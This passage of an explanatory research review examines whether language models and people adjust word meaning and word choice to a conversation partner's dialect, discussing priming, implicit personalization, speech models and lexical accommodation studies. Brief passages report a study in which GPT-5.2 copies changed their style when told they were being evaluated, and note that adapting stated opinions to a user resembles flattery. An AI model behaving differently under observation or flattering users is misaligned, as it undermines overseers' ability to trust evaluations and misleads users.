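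ChatGPT gave the less common meaning in 53% of replies when an earlier sentence had used the word with that meaning, compared with 33% when it had read no related sentence. For Vicuna, the figures were 32% and 15%. One earlier sentence among 44 raised ChatGPT's figure by 20 points, twice the change that the introduction made in the other experiment. A language model's interpretation of a word can evidently change considerably without any new information about the user.

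Some of this effect came from the models repeating words from the earlier sentence, such as answering "post" with "firm". When the researchers excluded these replies, the effect was smaller but still clear, with figures of 47% and 33% for ChatGPT and 15% and 9% for Vicuna.

The sentences with a synonym are more like the introductions, because neither contained the ambiguous word. After reading about a man who accepted a job, ChatGPT gave the job meaning of "post" in 38% of replies. That was only five points more than with no related sentence, and the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.057). Vicuna's rate rose by four points, which could easily be chance. So a related sentence had little effect unless it included the ambiguous word, but an introduction that mentioned neither bonnets nor hats changed ChatGPT's replies by ten points.

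This is a minor difficulty for the simplest version of the association account, in which any related word nearby favours a meaning. The synonym appeared in only one of 44 sentences, while the whole introduction pointed to one country and nothing early in the session pointed to the other. The association account could also include a learned link between American text and particular meanings, which a synonym would not activate. A fairer comparison would put the same amount of American text at the start of the session without attributing it to the user.

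Duan, Xiao and colleagues repeated the priming experiment with newer models and new human participants (*HLB*, 2024). People gave the less common meaning in 20% of replies after a sentence that contained the word and 18% after one with a synonym. For Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, the figures were 52% and 38%. The models resembled people less in this experiment than in any of the other nine in the benchmark. They scored between 2 and 26 on a human-likeness scale that runs up to 100, and in both the Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 families the larger model scored lower than the smaller one. If these low scores reflect excessive priming, as the Llama figures suggest, recent text may influence larger models' interpretations even more. A shift in interpretation after a speaker is introduced would then be less surprising, and a partner model would be less necessary to explain it.

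### Later models

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the word-meaning test with stated identities on models from 2025 or 2026, though the original would be cheap to rerun. The human-likeness benchmark covers 20 models and is based on the same 12 experiments, but Duan and colleagues kept only ten and left out both tests that varied the interlocutor. The closest successor, *Large language models but not humans are sensitive to the implied...*, replaces the stated identity with indirect cues such as spelling. It is therefore an open question whether, and how much, current models still shift their interpretation of words when a user states a dialect.

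Related studies of somewhat newer models do not include an interlocutor. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *From Word to World*, compared the word associations of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with those of people in the United States, Britain, Australia and New Zealand, and China. They had each model continue a sentence about the words people associate with a word such as "red". They measured how many of people's replies were among the model's 20 most probable, giving more weight to common replies. With no country in the prompt, both models came closest to the American replies. When the prompt named a culture, Llama's score rose from 43 to 61 out of 100 for the United States and from 36 to 49 for Britain.

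Naming a culture can therefore improve a model's word associations when there is no user from that culture to represent, as the association account predicts. But Dai and colleagues compared each prompt only with replies from the culture it named. Part of the improvement may have come from the longer prompt making the task clearer, rather than shifting the model towards British or American associations in particular.

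*RegioZH* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, including more recent ones, on 2,607 multiple-choice questions about Chinese expressions from mainland China, Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and Malaysia. Giving five of the models the role of an expert improved accuracy in 20 of the 25 combinations of model and region, but the average gains were small, from 1.1 points for mainland China to 3.9 for Hong Kong. These results do not show whether models adapt to who they are talking to, because the role described the model and not the user, and the questions already contained local wording.

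The benchmark suggests that models lack some of the regional knowledge they need to model a conversation partner. GPT-5.1, a later OpenAI model, answered 81% of the questions about mainland China correctly but only 58% of those about Singapore, on which people scored 80%. However, Zheng and colleagues think some of the errors come from models failing to use what they know, since changing the prompt can correct them.

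## Word meaning when the speaker's background must be inferred

Few people begin a conversation by stating their dialect, home city or degree course, so a chatbot usually has to infer the user's background, as the listeners in the accent experiments did with speakers.

### A typed game with people and with ChatGPT

A study presented in December 2024 at AMLaP Asia, a language processing conference in Singapore, compared people with ChatGPT. In the first of two experiments, 42 people did the word association task as a typed game with a partner who was really a script. The partner typed each word to match a definition. The targets were 36 words that can mean different things in American and British English. For "flat", for example, "level" counted as an American association and "housing" as a British one.

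Participants could learn their partner's background in one of four ways. Some partners stated it outright ("I'm from America"), and others mentioned watching *Saturday Night Live* or *EastEnders* when they introduced themselves. The rest only hinted at it during the game, through their vocabulary ("vacation" or "holiday") or spelling ("theater" or "theatre"). None of the four cues detectably shifted participants' replies towards the partner's dialect.

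In the second experiment, ChatGPT took the participant's place for 1,000 runs. The script's introduction now contained American or British cultural references, vocabulary or spelling. ChatGPT gave American associations 50.7% of the time with American partners and 34.8% of the time with British ones. Each kind of cue had an effect by itself (p < 0.001).

This 16-point gap is larger than the 10-point gap that Cai, Duan and colleagues (2024) found when the user stated a dialect. That is surprising, because "I am a British English speaker" is much better evidence of dialect than one British spelling. But the two experiments may have used different versions of ChatGPT and different sets of words, so the comparison is only suggestive.

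### Whether people really ignore typed cues

The condition that stated the partner's nationality was meant as a baseline, but it failed. If people don't shift even when they know the partner is American, their lack of response to "theater" doesn't show that they failed to infer where the partner came from. They may have noticed the spelling and not used it.

The conference abstract doesn't give the participants' own dialect, which also matters. American listeners showed no detectable accent effect in the earlier experiments, so a group of Americans would probably not have shifted in the typed game either.

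People can learn about a writer from text. Wu and Cai describe an experiment by Ryskin and colleagues in which people read what they took to be transcripts of someone's speech and corrected any wording the speaker seemed not to intend. Readers who had already seen the speaker swap words, as in "in the time of nick", were more likely to reverse the order in "the oven cleaned the grandmother" than readers who had seen a mixture of errors. But they had to think about what the speaker meant, whereas in word association people only give the first word that comes to mind.

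The sample may also have been too small to detect a modest effect. If all 42 people answered all 36 words, there were 1,512 replies, or 756 for each dialect. With about 30% American meanings and independent replies, the standard error of the difference between dialects would be

$$\sqrt{2 \times \frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{756}} \approx 0.024,$$

or 2.4 percentage points. Replies from the same person are not independent, however, because some people favour American meanings whoever they are talking to. If each person had only one partner, a correlation of just 0.05 between a person's replies would raise the standard error to about 4 points.

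The accent effect in British listeners averaged 8 points. On these assumptions, the typed game had a roughly even chance of detecting an effect that size across all four conditions combined, and a much smaller chance within any one. But it would very probably have detected a shift as large as ChatGPT's 16 points. So ChatGPT seems to be more sensitive to typed cues than people are, even if the human effect isn't exactly zero.

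The researchers suggest that language models may be better than people at inferring some characteristics of their conversation partners, or at using what they infer. The association account offers another explanation, which is that everything in the context can affect a language model's next prediction, relevant or not, while a person playing a quick word game can ignore how their partner spells "theatre".

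The effect of spelling is evidence against the simplest form of association, since "theatre" has no particular connection with housing. But the effect is consistent with the broader form, a learned link between British text and British meanings.

The human result also weakens the comparison in the 2024 study. ChatGPT's shift after a typed introduction looked human-like because human listeners had shifted after hearing an accent. When people also received the information in typed form, their responses no longer resembled ChatGPT's.

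### What colour is a football?

Jin, Heil and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Personalization in Language Models*, begin with a question whose answer depends on who is asking. Someone who asks what "color" a football is probably means the brown ball used in American football, while the spelling "colour" suggests the black and white ball used in soccer. "Football", like "bonnet", means different things in different dialects, and the only clue to its meaning here is the spelling of another word.

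Implicit personalization, in their terms, means inferring a user's background from the way they ask a question and then tailoring the response to it. They describe this with a causal graph, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. The prompt $x$ has one arrow to its meaning $s$ and another to the user's inferred background $b$. Both $s$ and $b$ then have arrows to the response $y$. A model personalizes if there are two backgrounds, $b_0$ and $b_1$, for which

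$$P(Y \mid \text{do}(B=b_0)) \neq P(Y \mid \text{do}(B=b_1)).$$

Here $\text{do}(B=b)$ means setting the inferred background to $b$ directly, while leaving the meaning of the question alone.

Jin and colleagues could not find and set this variable inside a model, so they changed the prompt, a method they call indirect intervention. They collected 203 pairs of American and British words, such as "metro" and "tube", and used GPT-4 to add words from one variety to each question without changing its meaning. They then replaced those words with their counterparts to make a second prompt, which should have the same meaning but suggest a different user. The researchers gave both prompts to the same model and compared the responses.

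They used 1,650 questions, half opinion questions from an existing dataset and half factual questions that they collected with GPT-4's help. They scored the similarity of each pair of responses from 0 to 1, with GPT-4 judging the free-text answers. In a statistical test, the typical similarity was below a preset threshold for all seven models (p < 0.005).

| Model | All questions | Factual | Opinion |
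|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Alpaca | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

Jin and colleagues write that GPT-4 personalizes most, with the largest mean difference between responses, but the scores don't support this. A higher score means that the two responses were more alike, and GPT-4's 0.85 is tied for the highest. The mistake may come from the notation, because the appendix labels the same scores with the symbol for a mean difference.

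GPT-4 adapted most on the opinion questions, though only by a point. It adapted least on the factual questions, which are closer to the football example. This may be because it more often gave an answer that suits both users, such as explaining that an American football is brown and a soccer ball is usually black and white. The overall scores are too close to show much about which model adapts more.

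The similarity scores also don't show whether the answers changed in the right direction. A model that told the American user about soccer and the British user about American football would get the same score as one that did the reverse. A model can also give different answers to the same prompt by chance, so a similarity below the threshold is evidence of personalization only if the threshold allows for this variation.

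Only some of the questions in Jin and colleagues' study depend on an ambiguous word. "What is the national flag?" has a different answer in each country, but none of its words changes meaning. Another question is whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable. If a model answers it differently for a British user, it is adapting its stated opinion, which is closer to flattery than to interpretation. Jin and colleagues don't report separate results for questions with an ambiguous word, such as the football one, so their study is much better evidence that dialect cues affect answers in general than that they affect word meaning.

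The causal graph also assumes that the wording of the prompt affects the response only through the question's meaning and the user's background. But if "colour" makes soccer-related words more probable by association, the answer could change without the model inferring anything about the user. Paired prompts show that the spelling matters, but the conclusion that it matters through an inferred background depends on the graph's assumption, which the comparison does not test.

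### Surprisal at words that don't fit the voice

Speech provides cues that a transcript leaves out. *Distinct social-linguistic processing between humans and large audio-language models* (Wu, Duan and Cai, 2025) tests whether two models that accept audio use these cues to predict what a speaker will say. It reuses the 80 Mandarin sentences from the study of brain responses to a man who mentions a manicure or his first pregnancy, and adds English versions.

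Each recording stopped just before the critical word, such as "pregnant", and the model had to continue the sentence in text. The researchers calculated the surprisal of the actual next word, given the instructions and the recording. They also measured its surprisal when the model received a written transcript instead, without the speaker's voice. Controlling for the transcript surprisal let them distinguish words that were unlikely for that speaker from words that were unlikely in that sentence regardless of who said it.

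Qwen2-Audio, a model with 7 billion parameters, responded to the voice. When the speaker didn't fit the content, its surprisal at the critical word was 0.41 bits higher in Mandarin (p = 0.037) and 0.73 bits higher in English (p < 0.001), which makes the word about 25% less probable in Mandarin and 40% less probable in English. For Ultravox 0.5, which has 8 billion parameters, the differences were less than 0.1 bits and could easily be due to chance.

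Neither model distinguished the social mismatches from the biological ones, whereas human listeners had a different kind of brain response to each. This contrast is partly due to the measure, since surprisal is a single number and can't show two kinds of response. Still, one would expect surprisal to rise more when a man talks about his first pregnancy than when he talks about his manicure, and Qwen2-Audio showed no sign of that. The estimate is imprecise, however, and doesn't rule out a difference of about half a bit.

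Wu and colleagues also found that words with higher surprisal in Qwen2-Audio produced larger N400 responses in people. This is weak evidence that the model uses the voice as people do, because unexpected words tend to produce a larger N400 whoever says them. The relation was no stronger for sentences that didn't fit the speaker. Ultravox's surprisal showed a similar but weaker trend (p = 0.078), even though Ultravox hardly responded to the voice.

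Wu and colleagues leave open whether these models represent a speaker as, say, a man, or have only learned that certain sounds and words occur together. Like the human brain studies, their experiment did not include a comparison with words that someone else had written.

### Accents in newer speech models

No one seems to have published a test of whether a speech model interprets "bonnet" differently when it is spoken in a British or an American accent. More recent studies show whether such a test would be likely to find an effect.

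To infer a speaker's background from their accent, a model must first be able to tell accents apart. In *The Voice Behind the Words*, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026) asked three speech models to identify six accents in 180 synthetic recordings. The models were right 19.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% for random guessing. They answered "Mainstream US English" 95% of the time and recognised southern British English only 10% of the time. The best of the three, Qwen3-Omni, identified the speaker's gender correctly in 98% of recordings but the accent in only 25%.

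A model might still respond to an accent that it can't identify. In the same study, the models' answers to identical questions were somewhat less helpful when the voice had an Eastern European accent. People who compared the answers without knowing about the accents rated those answers significantly lower than the answers to American voices. But the synthetic voices for each accent came from only two speakers, so the cause may have been something else about those voices.

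In *VoiceBBQ* (2025), a test of social bias, the speaker's accent and gender made almost no difference to Qwen2-Audio's bias scores but clearly affected those of LLaMA-Omni, which passes speech features to its language model nearly unchanged. Qwen2-Audio did respond to voices in the surprisal experiment, so it can apparently use a voice in one task and hardly use it in another.

Speech models often don't act on what they recognise about a speaker. Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, tested eight models, most of which could tell men's voices from women's. The models had to recommend a product for the speaker, such as a men's or a women's razor, and were explicitly told to go by the voice. They chose correctly for only 66% of female and 51% of male speakers. When the prompt also gave the speaker's gender in writing, their accuracy was high.

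A written description of the speaker can override what a model hears in the voice. *DEAF* (2026) gave models false statements such as "The speaker is an elderly woman". Audio Flamingo 3 scored 45% at judging speakers by their voice when only the spoken words conflicted with the voice, but 15% when the prompt misdescribed the speaker.

These results suggest that people and models use different cues. British listeners changed their interpretation of a word when they heard an accent, while participants in the typed game showed no detectable response to written cues. Models respond readily to written cues and much less reliably to voices. A speech model that received "bonnet" in a British accent might well ignore the accent, even if it would use the spelling "colour" as a cue in a typed message.

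*Afrispeech Semantics* (Okocha and Grant, 2026) is the closest test of whether accent affects how models interpret speech, though it treats any such effect as a mistake. Okocha and Grant played models equivalent utterances, including names, numbers and voice commands, in different African accents and checked whether the models drew different conclusions. The share of inferences that depended on the accent ranged from 33% for a version of Qwen2-Audio to 97% for Audio Flamingo 2. The higher figure may have little to do with accents, because Audio Flamingo 2 gave almost every item the same label in another of the study's tasks.

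Ignoring the accent is right for most utterances. A phone number, for example, is the same in any accent. But when a speaker says "bonnet", the accent is useful evidence of what they mean. A speech model that learned to disregard accents entirely would therefore fail tests on words like "bonnet", even if it passed tests on phone numbers.

### When the guess about a user's dialect is wrong

Spelling is a poor guide to nationality. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* notes that British conventions are also established in India, Nigeria, Australia and New Zealand, among other countries. An Australian who writes "colour" may use "football" for a sport other than soccer or American football. Jin and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with people who use British English but live in an American culture. The scripted partners in the experiments were much simpler cases, because all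 their cues pointed to the same country.

The harm from a wrong guess about a user's background would depend on how the language model made the guess. If a British spelling only makes British meanings more probable for nearby words, the error may fade as the conversation moves on. If the model has formed a lasting partner model of a British user, it could keep misreading words like "pants", "flat" and "football" until something makes it revise its view of the user. If the user is British, the same persistence would help the model keep reading those words correctly.

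People make this kind of mistake too. Wu and Cai describe an experiment by Lev-Ari in a region where "ferry" and "fairy" sound the same. Listeners followed spoken instructions to click on pictures, and the first few pictures were of imaginary beings such as a witch. The speaker then said "click the ferry". The screen showed a ferry and no fairy, but it also showed a mermaid, which fitted the theme. Listeners clicked the mermaid more often when the speaker was non-native and had made grammatical errors earlier. They trusted the speaker's words less, so they relied more on their own expectations and misunderstood a correct instruction.

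How a user writes can also affect the quality of the help they receive. Jin and colleagues had the same seven models write essays from 518 prompts in standard American English, in African-American English, and with errors typical of second-language speakers. Essay quality differed between these styles for six of the seven models, including GPT-4, by the study's criterion of a p-value below 0.017 for any pair of styles, although Jin and colleagues conclude that it differed only for Alpaca. The direction of the differences varied between models, so the results don't show a consistent disadvantage for one group.

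Researchers disagree about what a model should do with cues to a speaker's background. *SD-Eval* (2024), an earlier benchmark for spoken dialogue, gives credit for slang that suits the user's accent. Ambilduke and colleagues consider it appropriate for a model to use demographic information only when the user asks the model to, partly because an unrequested guess can lead to profiling or discrimination.

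Waiting for permission makes sense for product recommendations but is harder to apply to word meaning, because a model that receives an order for red pants has to interpret "pants" somehow. If it ignores the user's dialect, it will probably fall back on the American meaning, which is also a guess about the user and usually the wrong one for a British customer. When the evidence is weak, the model can cover both meanings in its answer, as with the two footballs. A shopping agent can't do that without buying both items, so it would do better to ask the customer first.

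## Choosing words to suit a listener, in people and in language models

A speaker choosing between "flat" and "apartment" already knows what they mean and only has to pick the word. If they say "apartment" to an American, they may be using a partner model, or they may be repeating a word the American just used, which requires no knowledge of the partner. Psychologists have debated these two explanations for decades, and both could apply to language models.

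### Names that suit one listener

Herbert Clark and Gregory Murphy argued in 1982 that speakers practise audience design, choosing expressions whose meaning their particular listener can work out. Allan Bell argued in 1984 that speakers also fit their style to their audience. His best-known evidence came from newsreaders in New Zealand who worked for two radio stations and pronounced words differently on each, although the news was much the same. Bell thought that speakers adapt most to the person they are addressing and less to people who are only listening in.

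In a 1987 experiment by Ellen Isaacs and Herbert Clark, pairs of people arranged postcards of New York by talking about them. Nobody told them how well their partner knew the city, but they found out almost immediately from the conversation and chose place names or descriptions accordingly.

Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark showed in 1996 that the choice of a name can also depend on what two people have said to each other earlier. When a set of pictures contained several shoes, speakers needed a specific name such as "pennyloafer". Later, when the set had only one shoe, "shoe" would have been enough, but speakers often kept the longer name. They did so more with the partner who had helped establish it than with a new partner. Brennan and Clark called such a temporary agreement a conceptual pact.

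Knowing that a partner is American could lead a speaker to say "apartment", but not to call the only shoe in view a pennyloafer. The speaker has to remember what they said to this partner to do that. Pacts are therefore better evidence than dialect words are that people keep track of individuals and not just groups.

### Convergence through priming

Martin Pickering and Simon Garrod proposed in 2004 that most of this convergence does not require speakers to model what their partner knows. Hearing "sofa" makes the word easier to retrieve, so the listener is more likely to say "sofa" than "couch" later. As this happens to both speakers, they end up using the same words. Pickering and Garrod regarded modelling the partner's mind as an optional and effortful strategy that people use mainly when the automatic process fails.

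*Lexical alignment in triadic communication* (2015) describes an experiment that separated the effect of a partner's words from that of other recently read words. Medical students used a flow chart to answer a patient's email, and each source used either technical or everyday medical terms. When the email and the flow chart used the same kind of term, the students adopted it. When the two sources differed, the students used both kinds. A flow chart has no background to take into account, so the students must have picked up some of their words because they had just read them.

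However, how much people repeat their partner's words depends on who they think the partner is. In a 2006 experiment by Pearson and colleagues, which Wu and Cai describe, participants exchanged messages with a computer program that a start-up screen presented as either basic or advanced. Participants reused the program's words more when they thought it was basic. Priming alone can't explain this difference, because the program behaved identically in both cases.

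Other experiments used a game in which a partner names a picture with one of two acceptable words, such as "bus" or "coach", and the participant later has to name the same picture. In a Mandarin version by Cai, Sun and Zhao (2021), the partner was really a set of recordings. Participants repeated the partner's word more often when they believed the partner was a child or a non-native speaker rather than a native adult. Ivanova, Branigan and colleagues (2021), in *Lexical Alignment to Non-native Speakers*, also found more repetition with non-native partners. The usual explanation is that people repeat a partner's word because they can be sure the partner knows it.

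People may also have social reasons for reusing a partner's words. Shine and Slevc (2025), in *Aspects of Linguistic Alignment Reflect Social, Not Communicative, Pressures*, varied the prestige of a partner's foreign accent and how easy it was to understand. Participants reused more of the partner's words when the accent had high prestige, but they didn't copy the partner's grammar more. A wish to be liked or to sound similar could explain this better than a wish to be understood. Either motive depends on some impression of the partner.

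Scripted games may also exaggerate how much people adjust. In a 1997 study by Bortfeld and Brennan, pairs of one native and one non-native speaker talked freely while matching pictures. They used nearly twice as many words as native pairs, but converged on shared expressions to about the same degree.

Priming and partner models therefore both seem to affect repetition in people. Recent words are easier to retrieve whatever their source, and speakers are more or less likely to use them depending on what they believe about their partner.

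### Speaking from one's own perspective

Speakers also sometimes fail to adapt when it would be easy. William Horton and Boaz Keysar (1996) asked people to describe a shape to a listener who either could or could not see a second shape for comparison. A relative term such as "small" is more useful to a listener who can see both shapes. Speakers who could take their time used such terms more when the listener could see the second shape, but speakers under time pressure made no such distinction. Horton and Keysar concluded that people first plan what to say from their own perspective and then adjust it for the listener if they have time.

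In *Talking to...uh...um...Machines*, Jacka, Peña and colleagues (2025) found something similar when the listener was a speech agent. Participants had to name a picture on a grid, such as a small bone. In some rounds both partners could see a larger bone, in some only the participant could see it, and in others there was no second bone. Participants said "small" far more often when there was a larger bone than when there wasn't, even if the agent couldn't see it. The odds of saying "small" were only about twice as high when both partners could see the larger bone as when only the participant could.

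An unnecessary "small" rarely causes a misunderstanding, so participants had little reason to correct themselves. A British speaker who says "flat" to an American is more likely to be misunderstood.

Victor Ferreira (2019) offers a way to reconcile these results with audience design. According to Wu and Cai, he distinguishes what speakers know about a listener before they start to speak, such as that the listener is a child, from peculiarities they notice only by checking a planned sentence. Speakers can use the first kind of fact from the outset, but using the second takes extra work. A partner's dialect is presumably a fact of the first kind, because it stays the same throughout a conversation, whereas what the partner can see may change from moment to moment. People could therefore be good at choosing between "flat" and "apartment" but poor at keeping track of who can see which bone.

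### "Flat" or "apartment"

A partner's accent influences which dialect's words people choose. In *What's in an accent?*, Cowan, Doyle and colleagues (2019) compared partners with American and Irish accents in a task where people had to refer to things. Participants used more American terms with the American-accented partner, whether they thought they were talking to a person or a machine.

Cai, Dunn and Branigan (2025), in *How do speakers tailor lexical choices according to their interlocutor's accent?*, examined whether such choices depend on a partner model or on the sound of the accent. Participants who knew both British and American English played a word puzzle in which a partner gave a definition and they supplied the word. For instance, both "flat" and "apartment" would be right for a home on one floor of a larger building. The partner never said either word, so participants couldn't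 repeat it.

Participants chose more American words when the partner sounded American. The effect was no weaker on trials where the definition was written and so carried no accent. When two partners with different dialects took turns, participants switched to the words of whichever partner they were answering.

In the comprehension experiments, an accent hardly affected how people understood unattributed written words. In the word puzzle, the written definition came from the partner. As a partner model would predict, people seem to apply what they learn from a voice to text from the same person, but not to text from no one in particular.

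Neither result alone rules out association. If an American voice had made participants think of America, that effect could have lasted through a written definition. The alternating partners make a lasting bias unlikely, but if each partner spoke just before the participant answered, the most recent accent could have brought its vocabulary to mind. To explain both results, a general association would have to last when the accent was absent yet change as soon as the partner did, so a partner model is the simpler explanation.

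The puzzle also isn't a pure test of audience design, because participants may have been working out which word their partner had in mind instead of choosing one their partner would understand. A British partner who describes a home on one floor, for example, probably has "flat" in mind. Working this out still requires knowledge of the partner's dialect, but it resembles comprehension as much as production.

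A related objection is that adapting to a partner can emerge from ordinary memory, as William Horton and Richard Gerrig argue. A partner reminds the speaker of words they have used together, as a place might remind someone of what happened there, so the speaker does not need to reason about what the partner knows. Wu and Cai accept this as a possible mechanism behind a partner model. On this view, the associations are tied to a particular partner, whereas in the association account any mention of America would have the same effect.

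### The word puzzle with ChatGPT and Vicuna

In 2024, Cai and colleagues gave ChatGPT and Vicuna a typed version of the puzzle, with the same British and American introductions as in their test of word meaning. The user then typed definitions, 28 of which call for different words in British and American English. The human study was still unpublished, so the chatbots could not have learned its results from a paper.

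| | ChatGPT | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| American expression after the British introduction | 91% | 65% |
| American expression after the American introduction | 93% | 88% |
| Change in the overall odds | 1.3 times | 3.9 times |
| Change in the odds within a definition | 81 times | 34 times |
| Trials excluded | 5% | 21% |

Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.005 for ChatGPT and p < 0.001 for Vicuna). The user never supplied the answer, so Vicuna's rise of 23 points is good evidence that a chatbot can fit its vocabulary to a user's stated dialect without copying the user's words. The association account could still explain the rise.

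When a user had just introduced themselves as British, ChatGPT still used an American expression nine times out of ten, which is a failure by the standards of audience design. In the test of word meaning, however, the same introduction led ChatGPT to give the British meaning 64% of the time.

This is hard to reconcile with Wu and Cai's proposal that, in people, a single partner model guides both comprehension and production. However, the two tests used different words, and some of the American expressions may be common in Britain too. ChatGPT may also have formed a model of the user but still defaulted to American words.

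ChatGPT's answers became more American as the session went on (p = 0.011), whereas in the test of word meaning they became less American. In both tests, it drifted towards the kind of answer it was already giving most often. Its own earlier answers may have caused this, because a chatbot that has answered "apartment" and "French fries" is then continuing American text, whatever the user said at the start. The influence of the introduction also weakened during the session (p = 0.030), though less than in the test of word meaning.

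### Why two points can be reliable and matter little

A low p-value doesn't mean that a difference is large, and with 1,000 runs of each definition even a very small one is detectable. If half of the runs followed each introduction, about 13,300 answers remained in each condition after exclusions. With independent runs, the standard error of the difference would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.92 \times 0.08}{13{,}300}} \approx 0.0033,$$

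or a third of a percentage point. A change of two points is six times that. The published analysis also allows for differences between definitions, which makes it more cautious, and the effect was still significant.

The coefficient behind that analysis is 4.39, which means that, for a given definition, the American introduction multiplied the odds of an American expression by about 81 ($e^{4.39} \approx 81$). Vicuna's coefficient was lower, at 3.54, even though its percentage rose more than ten times as much.

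This is possible because, as in the test of word meaning, a change in the odds hardly moves a percentage already near 0% or 100%. If ChatGPT gives the American word for a definition 99% of the time, multiplying the odds by 81 raises this to 99.99%, which no user would notice. Most of ChatGPT's answers must have been close to the ceiling already, so even a strong influence could hardly change the results.

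An average change of two percentage points over 28 definitions adds up to 56 points. A single definition could account for all of it, if the share of American answers to that one rose from 20% to 76% and the other 27 stayed the same. The introduction would then have a real effect on only one word.

For a user, the percentages matter more than the odds. If someone asked for 100 of these words and said they were British instead of American, about two of ChatGPT's answers and 23 of Vicuna's would change. Vicuna's figure is less certain because the researchers excluded a fifth of its answers, and they may have excluded more after one introduction than the other.

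Cai and colleagues also compared the chatbots with people from a pilot version of the puzzle. Both chatbots gave more American answers than people did. According to the published coefficients, an American partner about doubled people's odds of choosing an American expression. The researchers conclude that both chatbots were more sensitive to the partner than people were. This is believable for Vicuna, but the ChatGPT analysis has standard errors of 0.00, the same fault as in the test with trivia questions, so its p-values are meaningless.

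### Repetition in conversations with chatbots

In ordinary conversation, users supply many words that a chatbot can repeat. *Do language models accommodate their users?* measures how much 16 pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 and Llama 3 do this. A pretrained model has only learned to continue text, while an instruction-tuned one has been trained further to respond to requests. The models took over one speaker's part in existing dialogues from three collections, which contained everyday conversations, film scripts and radio interviews. This let the researchers compare each generated reply with what the original speaker had said at that point.

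They used four measures. One was the similarity in length between a reply and the message before it,

$$1 - \frac{|a-b|}{a+b},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two lengths. A 15-word reply to a 10-word message scores 0.8. The others were the similarity in the use of function words such as pronouns and articles, the overlap in proper nouns, and the share of words in the reply that were new.

In 38 of 48 comparisons (16 models on each of three collections), the models reused significantly more of the previous message's words than the human speakers had. They matched its length more closely in 30 and repeated more of its proper nouns in 17. Pretrained models generally converged more than instruction-tuned ones, but the excess repetition of proper nouns came from the instruction-tuned models.

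Some of this excess comes from the method. The researchers limited replies to 40 tokens, which ruled out long answers to short messages and so probably made the lengths more alike. Quantifiers such as "some" are among the function words measured, and the largest pretrained Llama model used fewer of them than the human speakers did. The shortfall was similar whether the previous message contained a quantifier (29%) or not (24%). Only 27% of the human utterances contained one, so a model that seldom uses quantifiers will often match the previous message by chance, which probably explains part of the excess convergence on quantifiers.

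Blevins (2026), in *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, examined real conversations instead. They came from WildChat, a collection of transcripts that ChatGPT users had agreed to share, and included up to 5,000 conversations in each of eight languages. For a feature $t$, such as the presence of a particular noun, the convergence of speaker B towards speaker A is

$$P(b^t = 1 \mid a^t = 1) - P(b^t = 1).$$

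The first term is how often B's reply has the feature when A's message has it, and the second is how often B's replies have it overall. For example, if ChatGPT uses the word "house" in 60% of replies to messages that contain it and in 10% of all replies, its score for "house" is 0.5. Blevins averaged the scores over 100 frequent nouns and, separately, over nine classes of function words.

| English conversations | Nouns | Function words |
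|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT towards its users | 0.442 | 0.068 |
| Users towards ChatGPT | 0.141 | 0.035 |
| People in everyday dialogues | 0.132 | 0.036 |
| People asking for technical help | 0.104 | 0.022 |
| People giving technical help | 0.103 | 0.020 |

ChatGPT converged on its users' nouns about three times as much as they did on its nouns. The users converged much as people do with one another. In all eight languages studied, ChatGPT converged more than its users did on both nouns and function words.

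Convergence showed no consistent trend over the course of a conversation. Of the 32 trends Blevins tested, 10 were significant, and they went in both directions. The lack of a steady increase doesn't rule out that a chatbot was gradually learning about its user. The measure only captures how each reply relates to the message before it, so it would miss a chatbot that applied what it had learned to new words.

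### Tailored or repeated words

The accommodation studies can't separate tailoring from copying. If a chatbot answers a British user's "flat" with "flat", it counts as convergence either way.

High scores for nouns may not reflect a choice of words. Blevins used only nouns with at least one synonym where the dictionaries allowed it, but a dictionary synonym often doesn't fit the sentence. An answer to a question about a house, for example, will usually use the word "house". The measure also counts a noun as present wherever it occurs in a message, so a long answer has many more chances to include the user's noun than a short human reply does. Messages in the English WildChat sample were, on average, about 15 times as long as those in the everyday dialogues and about 10 times as long as those in the technical ones.

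Common function words have the opposite problem, because they appear so often that their convergence scores have a low ceiling. If 95% of ChatGPT's replies contain an article anyway, its convergence on articles can't exceed 0.05. The low scores for these words therefore don't show that ChatGPT adapts to them only slightly.

*Do language models accommodate their users?* suggests that training may explain why instruction-tuned models mostly converge less than pretrained ones. Pretrained models learn from complete documents, often by a single author, and so learn to continue a text in the style in which it began. This would make them repeat their context regardless of who they were talking to. Instruction tuning could weaken this tendency because it rewards replies that add something new.

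The same study also suggests that models distinguish between the two speakers in a dialogue. In the original dialogues, each speaker's language resembled their own earlier turns more than their partner's. When a model took over one speaker's part, its first reply showed a similar pattern on most measures. However, the model was imitating a person whose earlier turns it could read. The experiment doesn't show whether a model can adapt to a user while keeping its own way of writing, as a chatbot has to.

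A description of an audience can affect a model's style even when nobody in that audience has written anything. In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (Covas and Hidalgo Toledo, 2026), copies of GPT-5.2 debated whether AI is conscious in 100 sessions, with five descriptions of who was observing. The share of distinct words in their messages rose by about 25% over a debate when the prompt said researchers were evaluating them, and by 18% when it said researchers were only an audience. The audience version also produced longer messages. The overall effect on vocabulary was modest (p = 0.031), and the difference in length may explain part of it, because longer texts tend to repeat more words. The models may also have responded to words in the prompts, such as "evaluated", without representing an audience.

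Vicuna's answers in the word puzzle are the clearest case of a model choosing dialect words that its user hadn't supplied. None of these studies examined cases where a user's words don't match their background, as when a Londoner writes "apartment" because the listing they are reading does. A chatbot that copies the user's words would say "apartment" too, and so might one that fits its words to the user, to keep to a name they now share. But the second chatbot would still call the elevator a "lift".

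## The probabilities behind choosing a meaning by speaker

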